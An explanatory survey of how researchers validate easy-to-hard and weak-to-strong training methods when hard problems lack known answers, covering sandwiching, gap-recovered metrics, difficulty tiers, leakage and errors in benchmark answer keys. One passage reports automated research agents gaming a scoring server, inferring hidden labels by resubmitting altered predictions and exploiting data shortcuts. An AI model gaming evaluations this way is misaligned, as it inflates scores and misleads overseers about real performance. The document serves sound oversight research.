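# Validating easy-to-hard methods when hard problems have no known answers

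## Why success on unlabelable problems cannot be measured directly

An easy-to-hard method trains or steers an AI model with labels on easy problems only, in the hope that the model will also do well on harder ones. Most language model training depends at some point on people writing the right answer or judging which of two answers is better. This works as long as they can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes easy-to-hard training as one response to tasks where people can no longer do this. Nobody knows the right answers to those tasks, so nobody can grade the model's work to see whether the method succeeded.

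Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on competition mathematics in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They used MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems in five levels of difficulty. Their training data included solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They trained a reward model, which scores proposed solutions, on the easy levels. In one version, it learned to predict whether human annotators had marked each step of a solution as right or wrong. A separate model, the generator, produced many attempts at the hard problems, and the reward model scored these attempts.

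Suppose the generator attempts a hard problem four times and answers 12 three times and 15 once. A plain majority vote picks 12. If the reward model scores each attempt that answered 12 at 0.2 and the one that answered 15 at 0.7, a vote weighted by score picks 15, by 0.7 to 0.6. Sun and colleagues also used the scores as the reward to train the generator further on hard problems without answers. Both uses depend on the scores still tracking correctness on harder problems.

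A reward model that works on easy problems might not work on hard ones. Correct solutions to easy problems also tend to look tidy, so a model that learned to reward tidiness could score nearly as well in training as one that learned to check algebra. The difference would appear on hard problems, where tidy solutions are more often wrong. Canavan and colleagues call properties like tidiness "salient non-truth features", and their examples include political leaning and agreement with a character in the prompt.

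### Answers, labels and tiers

The *ground truth* is the correct answer to a problem, whether or not anyone knows it. A *label* is the answer that someone has recorded, and it can be wrong. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), people who hold or are studying for a PhD can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong, even though the problems have objective answers.

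Ground truth can also exist for a very long time without a label. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859, and although it was true all along, nobody could reliably label it true for 167 years. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

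*Target problems* are the hard problems that people want to use a method on but nobody can label. A *stand-in* is a set of problems with known answers that researchers test instead. Sun and colleagues used levels 4 and 5 of MATH as a stand-in, keeping the answers out of training and using them for marking. They named the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of open questions in mathematics that includes the Riemann hypothesis, as a real case of hard problems without solutions.

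A *difficulty tier* is a group of problems that rank as about equally hard by some stated measure, and the choice of measure matters more than one might expect. Hase and colleagues used seven measures, among them school grade, length of the question and number of reasoning steps. In GSM8k, a set of school word problems, they counted two or three steps as easy and six to eleven as hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, left human opinion out of it. They gathered the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing:

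$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here θ is the tested model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When θ and β are equal, the model has a one-half chance of answering correctly. Kordi and colleagues sorted each set by β into ten tiers of equal size and compared the ranking with the human measures. The correlations were mostly weak. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation with β of 0.49 in GSM8K and −0.08 in MATH.

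How hard a problem is for people determines whether they can label it, while how hard it is for the model has more to do with whether easy-to-hard training carries over to it. Ranking problems by β requires knowing which answers were right, so nobody can place a target problem on the scale. How far the target problems lie beyond the easy ones is therefore partly a guess. This matters because Kordi and colleagues found that training helps less as the gap between tiers grows.

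### Who could supply the label, and when

"Hard to label" covers several situations, and only some of them put direct measurement out of reach.

Experts can label some problems that laypeople cannot, such as those in college-level physics or chemistry. Researchers can then withhold the experts' answers during training and use them only for evaluation. Sandwiching uses the same arrangement to test oversight by people less capable than the model, with experts scoring the result.

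In other cases experts can label the problem, but only slowly, expensively or with mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models and similar checkers can find errors in solutions to olympiad problems. Its annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, or more than two and a half hours per solution. Their labels exposed failures that cheaper tests had missed. One reward model scored 78.3 at finding the first error in a solution on an earlier test, but 37.3 on the new one. Difficulty may not explain the whole drop, because the new test also has more open-ended questions and takes its solutions from stronger models. The weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct. Without the experts' labels, such a checker would look just like an accurate one that had been given only good solutions.

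Some problems have answers that will become known only later. Pandit and colleagues gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their grand example of something hard to verify. About a year later, such a proof had appeared and several independent checking programs had passed it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution, written out in Lean, to another Millennium problem, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, as the blog Computational Complexity reported in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Outside mathematics, an experiment or an event may eventually supply the answer. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a framework for testing AI on long investigations, also scores how an investigation proceeds, partly because the outcomes of the most valuable problems may not be known for months or years.

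*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) questions whether formal proof is a general remedy. It argues that if an AI system writes a proof too long for people to inspect, they end up trusting the system they meant to test. The Riemann case largely answers this objection. The proof runs to 17 million lines, and people accepted it because separate programs had checked it and experts had vetted the short statement it proves. The paper's other objection, that many important tasks are hard to formalize, still stands.

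The last group consists of problems for which no answer will be available when someone has to act. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether a new and more capable AI system is safe to release. Developers cannot test this by releasing the system into situations where it could do serious harm, and a mistaken verdict of "safe" might come to light only through the damage. The paper separates crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, so the labels people write for them can mislead. Other tasks may have no single ground truth. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) mentions creative writing, where several outcomes can be valid. Measuring success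 on such tasks would first require deciding what success means.

Problems that experts can label, even if labeling is slow and expensive, can serve as stand-ins for the target problems. The target problems are those that won't be answered in time and those that haven't been answered yet.

### Measuring the gap recovered

With labels for the hard problems in hand, researchers often report how much of a certain distance a method closes. The distance starts at a weak baseline and ends at a ceiling, which is the accuracy the model reaches after training on correct labels for hard problems:

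$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{weak baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak baseline}}$$

All three quantities are accuracies on the same hard test problems. Suppose the weak baseline gets 55% right, the method 79% and the ceiling 85%. The method has gained 24 of a possible 30 points, so the gap recovered is 0.8. A value of 1 means the model did as well without the hard labels as with them, and a value of 0 means the method did no better than the baseline.

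The formula has two common forms, which differ in the baseline. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) train a large model on unreliable labels from a small one, the weak supervisor, as an analogy for people supervising a model more able than themselves. Their baseline is the small model's accuracy, and they call the result the performance gap recovered. Hase and colleagues compute a supervision gap recovered, and their baseline is the accuracy of the large model answering from a bare prompt, with no training on the task. They use this baseline because a large model without supervision can greatly outperform a small model with it.

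The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. If the large model in the example already gets 70% right from a bare prompt, the same method recovers 9 points out of 15, or 0.6. If it gets 80%, the result is −0.2, meaning the method made the model worse, though the result measured against the weak supervisor would still be 0.8. Sun and colleagues decided against any such ratio because models trained only on easy problems sometimes passed the supposed ceiling. One of their models scored 34.0% on a test where an earlier system, trained on all difficulty levels, scored 33.0%.

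The formula cannot be computed on target problems because nobody has the correct answers. The method's 79% and the baseline's 55% are the shares of answers that match the correct ones, and the ceiling requires correct labels for hard problems both to train the model and to grade it. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that correct labels would not be available in the setting they ultimately care about, and Canavan and colleagues say the same of the labels in their own tests.

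Researchers also use hard labels while developing a method, before they compute the final score. Sun and colleagues decided when to stop reinforcement learning by checking accuracy on validation problems from all five levels. Burns and colleagues compared results with the correct answers while improving their methods, though they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks to limit the effect. On target problems, researchers would lack this guidance as well as a final score.

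*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a recent project at Anthropic, shows how much can depend on having labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to find better ways of training a strong model under a weak one. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine agents recovered 0.97 within five days. The agents never saw the labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the labels and returned the fraction of the gap recovered. Wen and colleagues call such a task outcome-gradable. They needed a further labelled test to find out whether one of the agents' best ideas would also work on a production model, where the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they had not elicited the model's preferences well enough.

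### Solving, eliciting and knowing

A claim that an easy-to-hard method "works" on hard problems can conflate three questions: whether the model can solve the problem, whether the method gets the model to give its best answer, and whether anyone can tell if that answer is correct. Suppose the generator makes a thousand attempts at a hard problem. If all of them are wrong, the model lacks the capability, and no way of choosing among them will help. If one is right but the reward model ranks it near the bottom, the model had the capability and the method failed to elicit it. If the reward model ranks the right one first, both the model and the method have succeeded, but the people reading the result may still be unable to tell.

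The gap recovered metric concerns the middle question. Burns and colleagues hope that a weak supervisor only has to elicit capabilities the strong model already has, rather than teach it new ones, and their ceiling is a rough measure of the most the model can do. Hase and colleagues suspect that easy training data works in a similar way.

Whether anyone can tell if an answer is correct depends a good deal on the task. Sun and colleagues built their method on the idea that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. A completed Sudoku, for example, is quick to check, however long it took to fill in. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that for other tasks, most clearly factual recall, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as solving the problem. Yang and colleagues add that when problems are near or above expert difficulty, human evaluators may need a model's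 help to spot errors. The evaluation then depends partly on whether that help is reliable.

A better statistic cannot make up for missing labels either. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves this for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model could give the same answers with the same confidence in two possible worlds, one where its confidence is accurate and one where it is far off. Any procedure that never uses the true answers receives identical data in both worlds and returns the same estimate of calibration error. In at least one world, that estimate must be wrong by at least half the difference between the two true calibration errors. With few restrictions on how badly calibrated the model may be, the worst-case error of the estimate is at least one half on a scale from 0 to 1, and neither more unlabeled data nor a more capable judge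 reduces it.

The theorem is about the worst case. Evidence without labels can still be useful if we have some reason to rule out one of the two worlds. But that reason is an assumption about how models behave on hard problems, and testing it on those problems may be circular.

Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence. Some of it comes from problems with answers that experts know but withhold, that a superhuman narrow system such as a chess engine supplies, or that someone chose before building the problem. When no answers are known, researchers check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other and whether other models agree, wait for partial or delayed feedback, and examine the model's internal representations.

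## Experiments that withhold expert labels

Researchers can simulate a lack of known answers with problems that experts have already solved. They train the model using only the easy problems' labels, then grade its answers to the hard problems against the withheld labels.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a version of this design with human participants in 2021. It needs a task at which a model is already more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or from anything the experts have written. The experts grade the result at the end.

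Cotra's example was medical advice. A large language model has learned from more medical research than any one doctor could read, along with a great deal of outdated and mistaken material. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or textbooks. They would be in roughly the position everyone will be in with a model more capable than any expert, except that doctors could check the advice afterwards.

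Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the design as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts judge whether they were right only after that. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight technique and start again. The goal is a technique that works on the first attempt without experts, because no experts can judge the results on the target problems, so researchers can't use those results to revise the technique.

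Bowman and colleagues then ran a simplified experiment with a chat assistant of 52 billion parameters. Participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it, and existing answer keys took the place of the experts. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school, college and professional practice exams. The other was QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it.

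| Who answered | MMLU (% correct) | QuALITY in five minutes (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than either they or the model did alone, which was encouraging for such a simple technique. But after each question, the interface showed participants the correct answer, which nobody would have on target problems. Bowman and colleagues wanted them to learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The feedback probably taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second half of the work. However, it spared them the hardest part of the job, which is deciding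 without an answer key whether a way of working has become reliable.

The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. On MMLU, their confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right on 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions. The experimenters needed the withheld labels to find these errors. Some participants had accepted plausible-sounding false claims from the model because they knew too little to check them.

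The results also exclude one participant from each task. These two scored 84% and 89% without help, far above the others and above the model. Someone who outperforms the model cannot serve as a non-expert, so the design more or less requires excluding them. Excluding them also makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless.

### A small model in place of the non-experts

Later experiments mostly replaced the human participants, making the work cheaper and easier to repeat. In the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, a small model stands in for the non-expert. It learns from correct labels for half of a dataset, then labels the other half to train the large model. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

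The share of the gap recovered varied widely between tasks. On 22 language datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain training recovered about 25% of the gap. That rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training objective to reinforce the large model's own confident answers, even where they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, plain training recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors and over 40% when the two models were close in size. On the comparisons of chatbot responses used to train ChatGPT's reward models, plain training recovered roughly 10% and almost never more than 20%. That last task is the closest of the three to how developers steer their models, so the good results on language datasets are weak evidence of how well these methods would work for that purpose.

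These labels were unreliable, whereas an easy-to-hard method has correct labels but only for easy problems. Burns and colleagues also tested that case, using chess puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates puzzles and players on the same Elo scale. Each attempt at a puzzle counts as a game between player and puzzle, so a puzzle that strong players fail to solve gets a high rating. The researchers trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300, and tested them on puzzles of every rating.

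Over the whole test set, puzzle training clearly improved the models. The benefit often lasted up to a rating of 1500 or more, well outside the training range. On puzzles rated 2000 and above it disappeared, and some models did slightly worse than before training. If the test had stopped at 1500, the method would have looked successful. The ratings are an imperfect guide to difficulty here, because they describe the whole sequence of moves and the models only had to predict the first one. Still, this is a clear example of a method that works on moderately harder problems and fails on much harder ones.

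### Easy labels that seemed almost as good as hard ones

Hase and colleagues got a much more encouraging result. Their main model was the largest version of Llama-2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They put eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, or trained it lightly on 160. The test questions came from four sets: school science, high-school and college questions in five technical subjects, yes/no trivia that requires combining several facts, and the word problems of GSM8k. With easy examples in the prompt, the model recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on hard questions. For the two science sets, easy and hard examples worked equally well.

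Ten easy examples do more than show the model what an answer should look like. When Hase and colleagues used trivially simple questions in the same format, accuracy on hard questions still depended on how difficult the examples were. They also found that if hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same money on easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. On the college questions, easy labels also gave higher accuracy once 10% of them were wrong, assuming an error rate of 20% for hard ones.

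The measures of difficulty correlated only weakly with one another. A college-level question can be short, and a question with a long answer can need little thought. The finding held for each measure separately, and the weak correlation makes that stronger evidence. But a question that is hard by one measure may be easy by all the others, which leaves some doubt about how much harder the hard questions were.

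The results were weaker when the difference in difficulty was larger. When Hase and colleagues tested the model on college questions, it recovered 74% of the performance gap with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with third-grade examples. Recovering 57% is still impressive given how far third-grade science is from college physics, but the experiment doesn't show how far recovery would fall if the difference were larger still.

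Sun and colleagues trained on levels 1 to 3 of MATH and scored 34.0% overall, but nearly all of the improvement from reinforcement learning was on the levels for which the method had labels. The generator's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easy problems and from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard ones. The percentages imply that about 260 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the generator solved roughly three more hard problems than before.

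The reward model did better at choosing among finished answers. Votes weighted by its scores beat plain majority votes, and by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. Sun and colleagues found something similar in programming, using a reward model trained only on introductory exercises. A 34-billion-parameter generator solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with a single attempt, and 10.7% when it wrote sixteen programs and the reward model picked one. On competition-level problems, the success rate rose from one in a hundred to three in a hundred, which is too few solved problems to support a firm conclusion.

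### Ten tiers instead of two

Kordi and colleagues re-examined these findings in November 2025 and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They ranked the questions with the Rasch model, which belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. The only input is a grid showing which test takers got which questions right. For each set of questions, the grid covered between 4,354 and 5,870 language models, with results from a public leaderboard.

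On the Rasch scale, a language model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. Fitting searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the whole grid. A question that only the strongest models got right is rated very difficult, regardless of how a teacher would rate it, and so is a question with a wrong answer key. As a check, Kordi and colleagues tested newer models not used in the ranking and found that these models' accuracy fell as the estimated difficulty rose.

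For the main experiment, they trained seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on one tier of one benchmark at a time. They then tested each model on the other nine tiers and subtracted its score from before training. The gains were concentrated in the tiers next to the training tier and shrank further away, where some models scored worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, a model trained on the easiest tier did well on the neighboring tiers, but its performance dropped quickly from the sixth tier up. Training on hard tiers did not reliably help on easy ones either.

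Kordi and colleagues first explain the contrast with earlier results, where 70% to 100% of the gap was recovered, by how difficulty is measured. A tier that people find hard contains many questions that models find easy, and a model can do well on the tier by answering those. Burns and colleagues ran into the same problem when they had GPT-4 judge which questions were harder. Models trained on the easy questions did very well on the rest, but the researchers suspected that noise in the rankings had inflated the result. Kordi and colleagues also used ten tiers where earlier studies had two or three, so their comparisons include much larger jumps in difficulty.

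The two studies also report different measures. Hase and colleagues divided the gain from easy labels by the gain from hard labels, while Kordi and colleagues reported the gain itself. Suppose a model scores 60% before training, 61% after training on easy labels and 61.2% after training on hard ones. The gap recovered is 0.83, which sounds excellent, but the gain is only one percentage point. Both figures are accurate. The first measures how close easy labels come to matching hard labels, and the second measures how much easy labels improve the model.

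The models may matter too. Kordi and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions, so a little extra training may have had less ability left to bring out. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, which has had no such training. Kordi and colleagues also trained only generators, the models that produce answers. Their results therefore provide little evidence about Sun and colleagues' reward models, which were supposed to carry over to hard problems better than generators do.

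In all the experiments with several distances (the chess puzzles, the school grades and the ten tiers), the benefit of easy labels falls as the test problems get harder, but the rate of decline differs between experiments. A good score at one distance is therefore weak evidence about performance at a greater one, and nobody knows the distance to the target problems.

### Answers the model has already seen

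Even when an experiment withholds labels from the training method, the model may have already learned them in pretraining, because popular test questions circulate online with their answers. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues could rule out that the hard questions were in their models' pretraining data.

Memorization matters more here than it would on an ordinary test. If a model has memorized the hard answers, training on a few easy examples may be enough to make it produce them. Training on hard labels would then add little, so the fraction of the gap recovered would be close to 1. The experiment would seem to prove that easy training carries over to hard problems, when it had only shown that easy training brings out memorized answers. That effect would not help with the target problems, which have no known answers to memorize.

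The model may also have trained on material similar to the test, even if it never saw the test itself. Burns and colleagues think it likely that GPT-4's training data included simple science questions resembling theirs. The data also included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. They expect future models to have abilities that no human text demonstrates. Such abilities may be harder to elicit, so they warn that their results could be too optimistic.

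"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tried to rule out leakage, the possibility that strong models had already learned the answers in pretraining, by using image models pretrained without labels. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. Trained on AlexNet's labels, two strong models recovered 58% and 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and their own accuracy when trained on correct labels. Neither model could have learned the answers beforehand, so leakage cannot fully explain weak-to-strong results. The experiment did not separate easy images from hard ones, so it does not show whether leakage explains easy-to-hard results.

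Hase and colleagues recommend private test questions, or questions written after a model's training data was collected. Questions of the second kind go out of date quickly, because the next model may well be trained on them.

### Tuning the method on the withheld labels

Hard labels can also leak through the researchers. Each time they look at the score on the hard tier and keep the version that did better, the labels have influenced the method.

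Burns and colleagues measured the effect of one such choice, when to stop training. Large models trained on weak labels often improve at first and then get worse as they learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the correct labels peaked recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap than using the weak labels to decide when to stop, and 15 points more than training to the end. Burns and colleagues call using the correct labels this way cheating and do not accept it as a valid method, but Sun and colleagues' published scores rest partly on stopping decisions of this kind.

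Picking the best of many attempts inflates the result, even when every choice is made in good faith. If 150 methods that would each get 70% right in the long run are tested on the same 250 questions, the best would score about 78% by luck alone, assuming independent errors. With a weak baseline of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, that method would appear to recover 90% of the gap, although each method truly recovers half.

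Wen and colleagues' automated researchers took this kind of search much further than people would. The agents scored 0.97, against 0.23 for human tuning, but they had unlimited access to the scoring server, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge essentially turned the test set into a validation set. One strategy was to train with many random seeds, keep the model that happened to score best and use it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out the hidden labels of the five examples they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. A cap on submissions stopped such tricks only when it was as tight as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of research.

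Agents also found shortcuts that did not involve the server. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries.

To test how well the 0.97 result held up, the team applied the two best methods to datasets the agents had not worked on, changing only the settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in math and 0.47 in programming, where the human-tuned baseline had recovered about half as much. The second recovered 0.75 in math but made the model worse at programming. It relied on answers the strong model gave before any training, and those were much worse for code. The trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, showed no clear gain.

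So the agents had found something that worked beyond one set of labels, but the 0.97 result was a poor predictor of how well it would work elsewhere. Anthropic says the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given. In math and programming, some methods that exploited quirks of the data also scored well on the team's out-of-distribution questions, which came from a different source, and Wen and colleagues now advise testing on entirely new datasets.

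A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, separated the stages more strictly. Agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery, by optimizing scores on three to five benchmarks for each. The researchers then chose among the leading methods using a further benchmark that the agents never saw. For the final test, they used Petri, a tool that holds simulated conversations with a model to provoke bad behavior, and selected nothing based on its results. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every audit.

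Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison with human researchers uses a figure for the agents that is too high, because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Benchmarks for these failures already exist, so their problem is not an easy-to-hard one. But using separate data for optimizing, choosing and final testing would work just as well with difficulty tiers.

### When the hard tier is no longer hard

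Measuring the gap recovered also requires a gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Sun and colleagues' trained generator solved 16% of the problems in MATH levels 4 and 5, but current models solve nearly all of them, so their baseline, method and ceiling scores are all near 100%.

If a test has 500 questions, a baseline of 96% and a ceiling of 98%, the gap is only ten questions. The standard error of a score in that range is about 0.8 points, or four questions, so chance alone can move the fraction of the gap recovered by 0.4 in either direction. Because the ratio looks more precise than it is, the accuracies should be printed next to it.

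Training can also appear not to carry over when the models had little room to improve. In Kordi and colleagues' results, the school science questions of ARC show almost no gain on any test tier, whichever tier the models trained on. The training may not have carried over, or the models may have had little left to gain, and we can't tell which from the gains alone. It would help to know how much a model improves when it trains on other questions from the same tier as the test, but those cells are blank in the charts.

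Sandwiching has an equivalent problem. The model has to be better than the non-experts and worse than the experts, so who qualifies for each group changes as models improve. Bowman and colleagues lost two participants because they were better than the model. With a stronger model, those two could have stayed, but the experts might no longer have been good enough to grade it. Harder questions put the model back between the two groups for a while, but fewer people can supply or check the labels.

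### What a good validation would report

A convincing experiment would sort questions into several tiers, ranked by at least one measure of difficulty for people and one for models. For each tier, it would report the model's accuracy before training, after the easy-to-hard method, and after training on labels from that tier, with margins of error. Readers could then see whether a high share of the gap recovered reflects a large gain or a tiny gap. The questions in the upper tiers should be private or newer than the model's training data.

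The main result would be a curve showing how the method's benefit changes with distance from the training problems. A single average is not enough, because in the chess experiment the average was good even though the method failed on the hardest problems. Researchers could also test the curve's predictions by developing a method on the lower tiers and writing down what the curve implies for the highest tier before looking at its labels. If they expected to recover 60% of the gap and recovered 58%, they would have some reason to trust the curve a little beyond the last tier, whereas recovering only 10% would show that the curve is unreliable even where people can still check the answers.

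This only works if the labels for the highest tier stay hidden until the method is final. Chen and colleagues took the useful precaution of requiring their agents to file a description of each method before seeing any result, and not letting them rewrite it afterwards. Researchers should also report how many methods they tried and how often they scored each tier, since a score of 0.9 from a single attempt is much stronger evidence than 0.9 from the best of 150. After one use, the top tier becomes ordinary development data, so experts have to label a new one for the next method.

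## Errors and expert disagreement in the hardest answer keys

Grading a method against withheld labels works only if the labels are right. In 2025 and 2026, researchers rechecked two of the hardest tests for AI models, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. They found faults in 15% to over 40% of the questions, depending on the test and on what they counted as a fault.

### How many questions the audits faulted

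FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians review every problem. Second reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20 of a random sample of problems.

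That estimate now looks far too low. In May 2026, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the organization believed most of the flags. It promised a thorough human review and released a corrected version on 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* breaks this down:

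| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Tier 4 has so few problems that the five-point difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI's removal rates differed more, at 14% of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2% of the others, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

The new rate is about eight times the 2024 estimate. Changes to the collection and to what counts as an error may explain part of the difference. But many of these problems take a specialist hours or days to solve, and a reviewer can find a solution convincing without solving the problem independently, so the 2024 estimate may mostly have measured the errors a second reader notices. The errors affected results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls them "small but critical" and reports higher scores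 for all models, though the models' ranking stayed similar.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions on subjects from mathematics to classics. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using independent experts and Crow, an agent that searches the scientific literature. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. Ríos (2025) adds in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the literature supported about half of the answers, while around 20% depended on interpretation.

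The test's makers reported a lower figure in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), where experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% overall.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. AI models also attempted the questions repeatedly, which showed where their answers differed from the key. A final group of experts decided which questions were sound, and only 668 passed unchanged. Two independent teams then proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and the final group chose between the proposals or combined them. They repaired 1,143 questions and left 689 unresolved.

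The repaired questions make up 46% of the test, but some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The score gains give a better estimate of how many questions had a changed problem or answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%, on the text-only questions changed in this way, and by 10 points on the whole text-only test. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they were about 26% of the text-only test, and the results for most of the other models imply the same share. Over the full test, seven models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points, slightly more than the 7 to 10 in the paper's abstract.

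### Wrong keys, ambiguous questions and real disagreement

A key is wrong if the question has a correct answer and the key gives a different one. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for a formula for the dimension of a certain space in geometry. Zhai and colleagues report that the key's formula fails when checked against small cases. The correct formula is n(n+1)/2.

An ambiguous question has no single answer until someone clarifies it. Another question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have only ever made five atoms of oganesson, that it may be neither a gas nor noble, and that published inventories of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A chemist could defend either oganesson or radon, depending on whether the question includes elements that exist only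 in a laboratory.

It can be hard to tell a wrong key from an ambiguous question. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. One question was how often a model would accept its own drafts. The answer in the key was less than 1, because real hardware introduces small numerical differences between the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, and classified the original as wrong. They could equally have classified the question as ambiguous, because it did not specify theory or practice.

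Experts can also understand a question the same way and still disagree because the evidence is mixed, as is common in medicine. The key then records one side of an unresolved dispute, and a model that takes the other side loses the point. Dropping such questions makes a test cleaner but less like target problems on which experts disagree.

Because of these differences, a disagreement rate is not an error rate. Suppose three reviewers check a question with a correct key, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. At least one of them will object 27% of the time, but a majority will object only about 3% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues' disagreement rate rose from 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when they counted every question that at least one expert disputed.

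*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One specialist answered each question and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it before a second specialist answered. Skilled people from other fields also tried each question with full access to the web. The specialists, who had or were studying for a PhD in the field, chose the recorded answer 65% of the time, or 74% after allowing for clear mistakes that they recognized afterwards. The other participants chose it 34% of the time, despite taking more than half an hour per question on average.

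Even after those allowances, specialists disagreed with the key on about a quarter of the questions. Some of those keys may be wrong, but in other cases the specialist may have made a mistake without realizing it. The test's Diamond subset of 198 questions consists mainly of questions that both specialists got right. That filter should remove many wrong keys, but it also removes sound questions that are too hard for most specialists, which are the ones most like the target problems.

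### Why the hardest tests collect wrong keys

A question with a wrong key looks difficult, because a model that answers it correctly gets no credit. If test makers keep only the questions that models fail, they throw out many sound questions and almost none of those with wrong keys.

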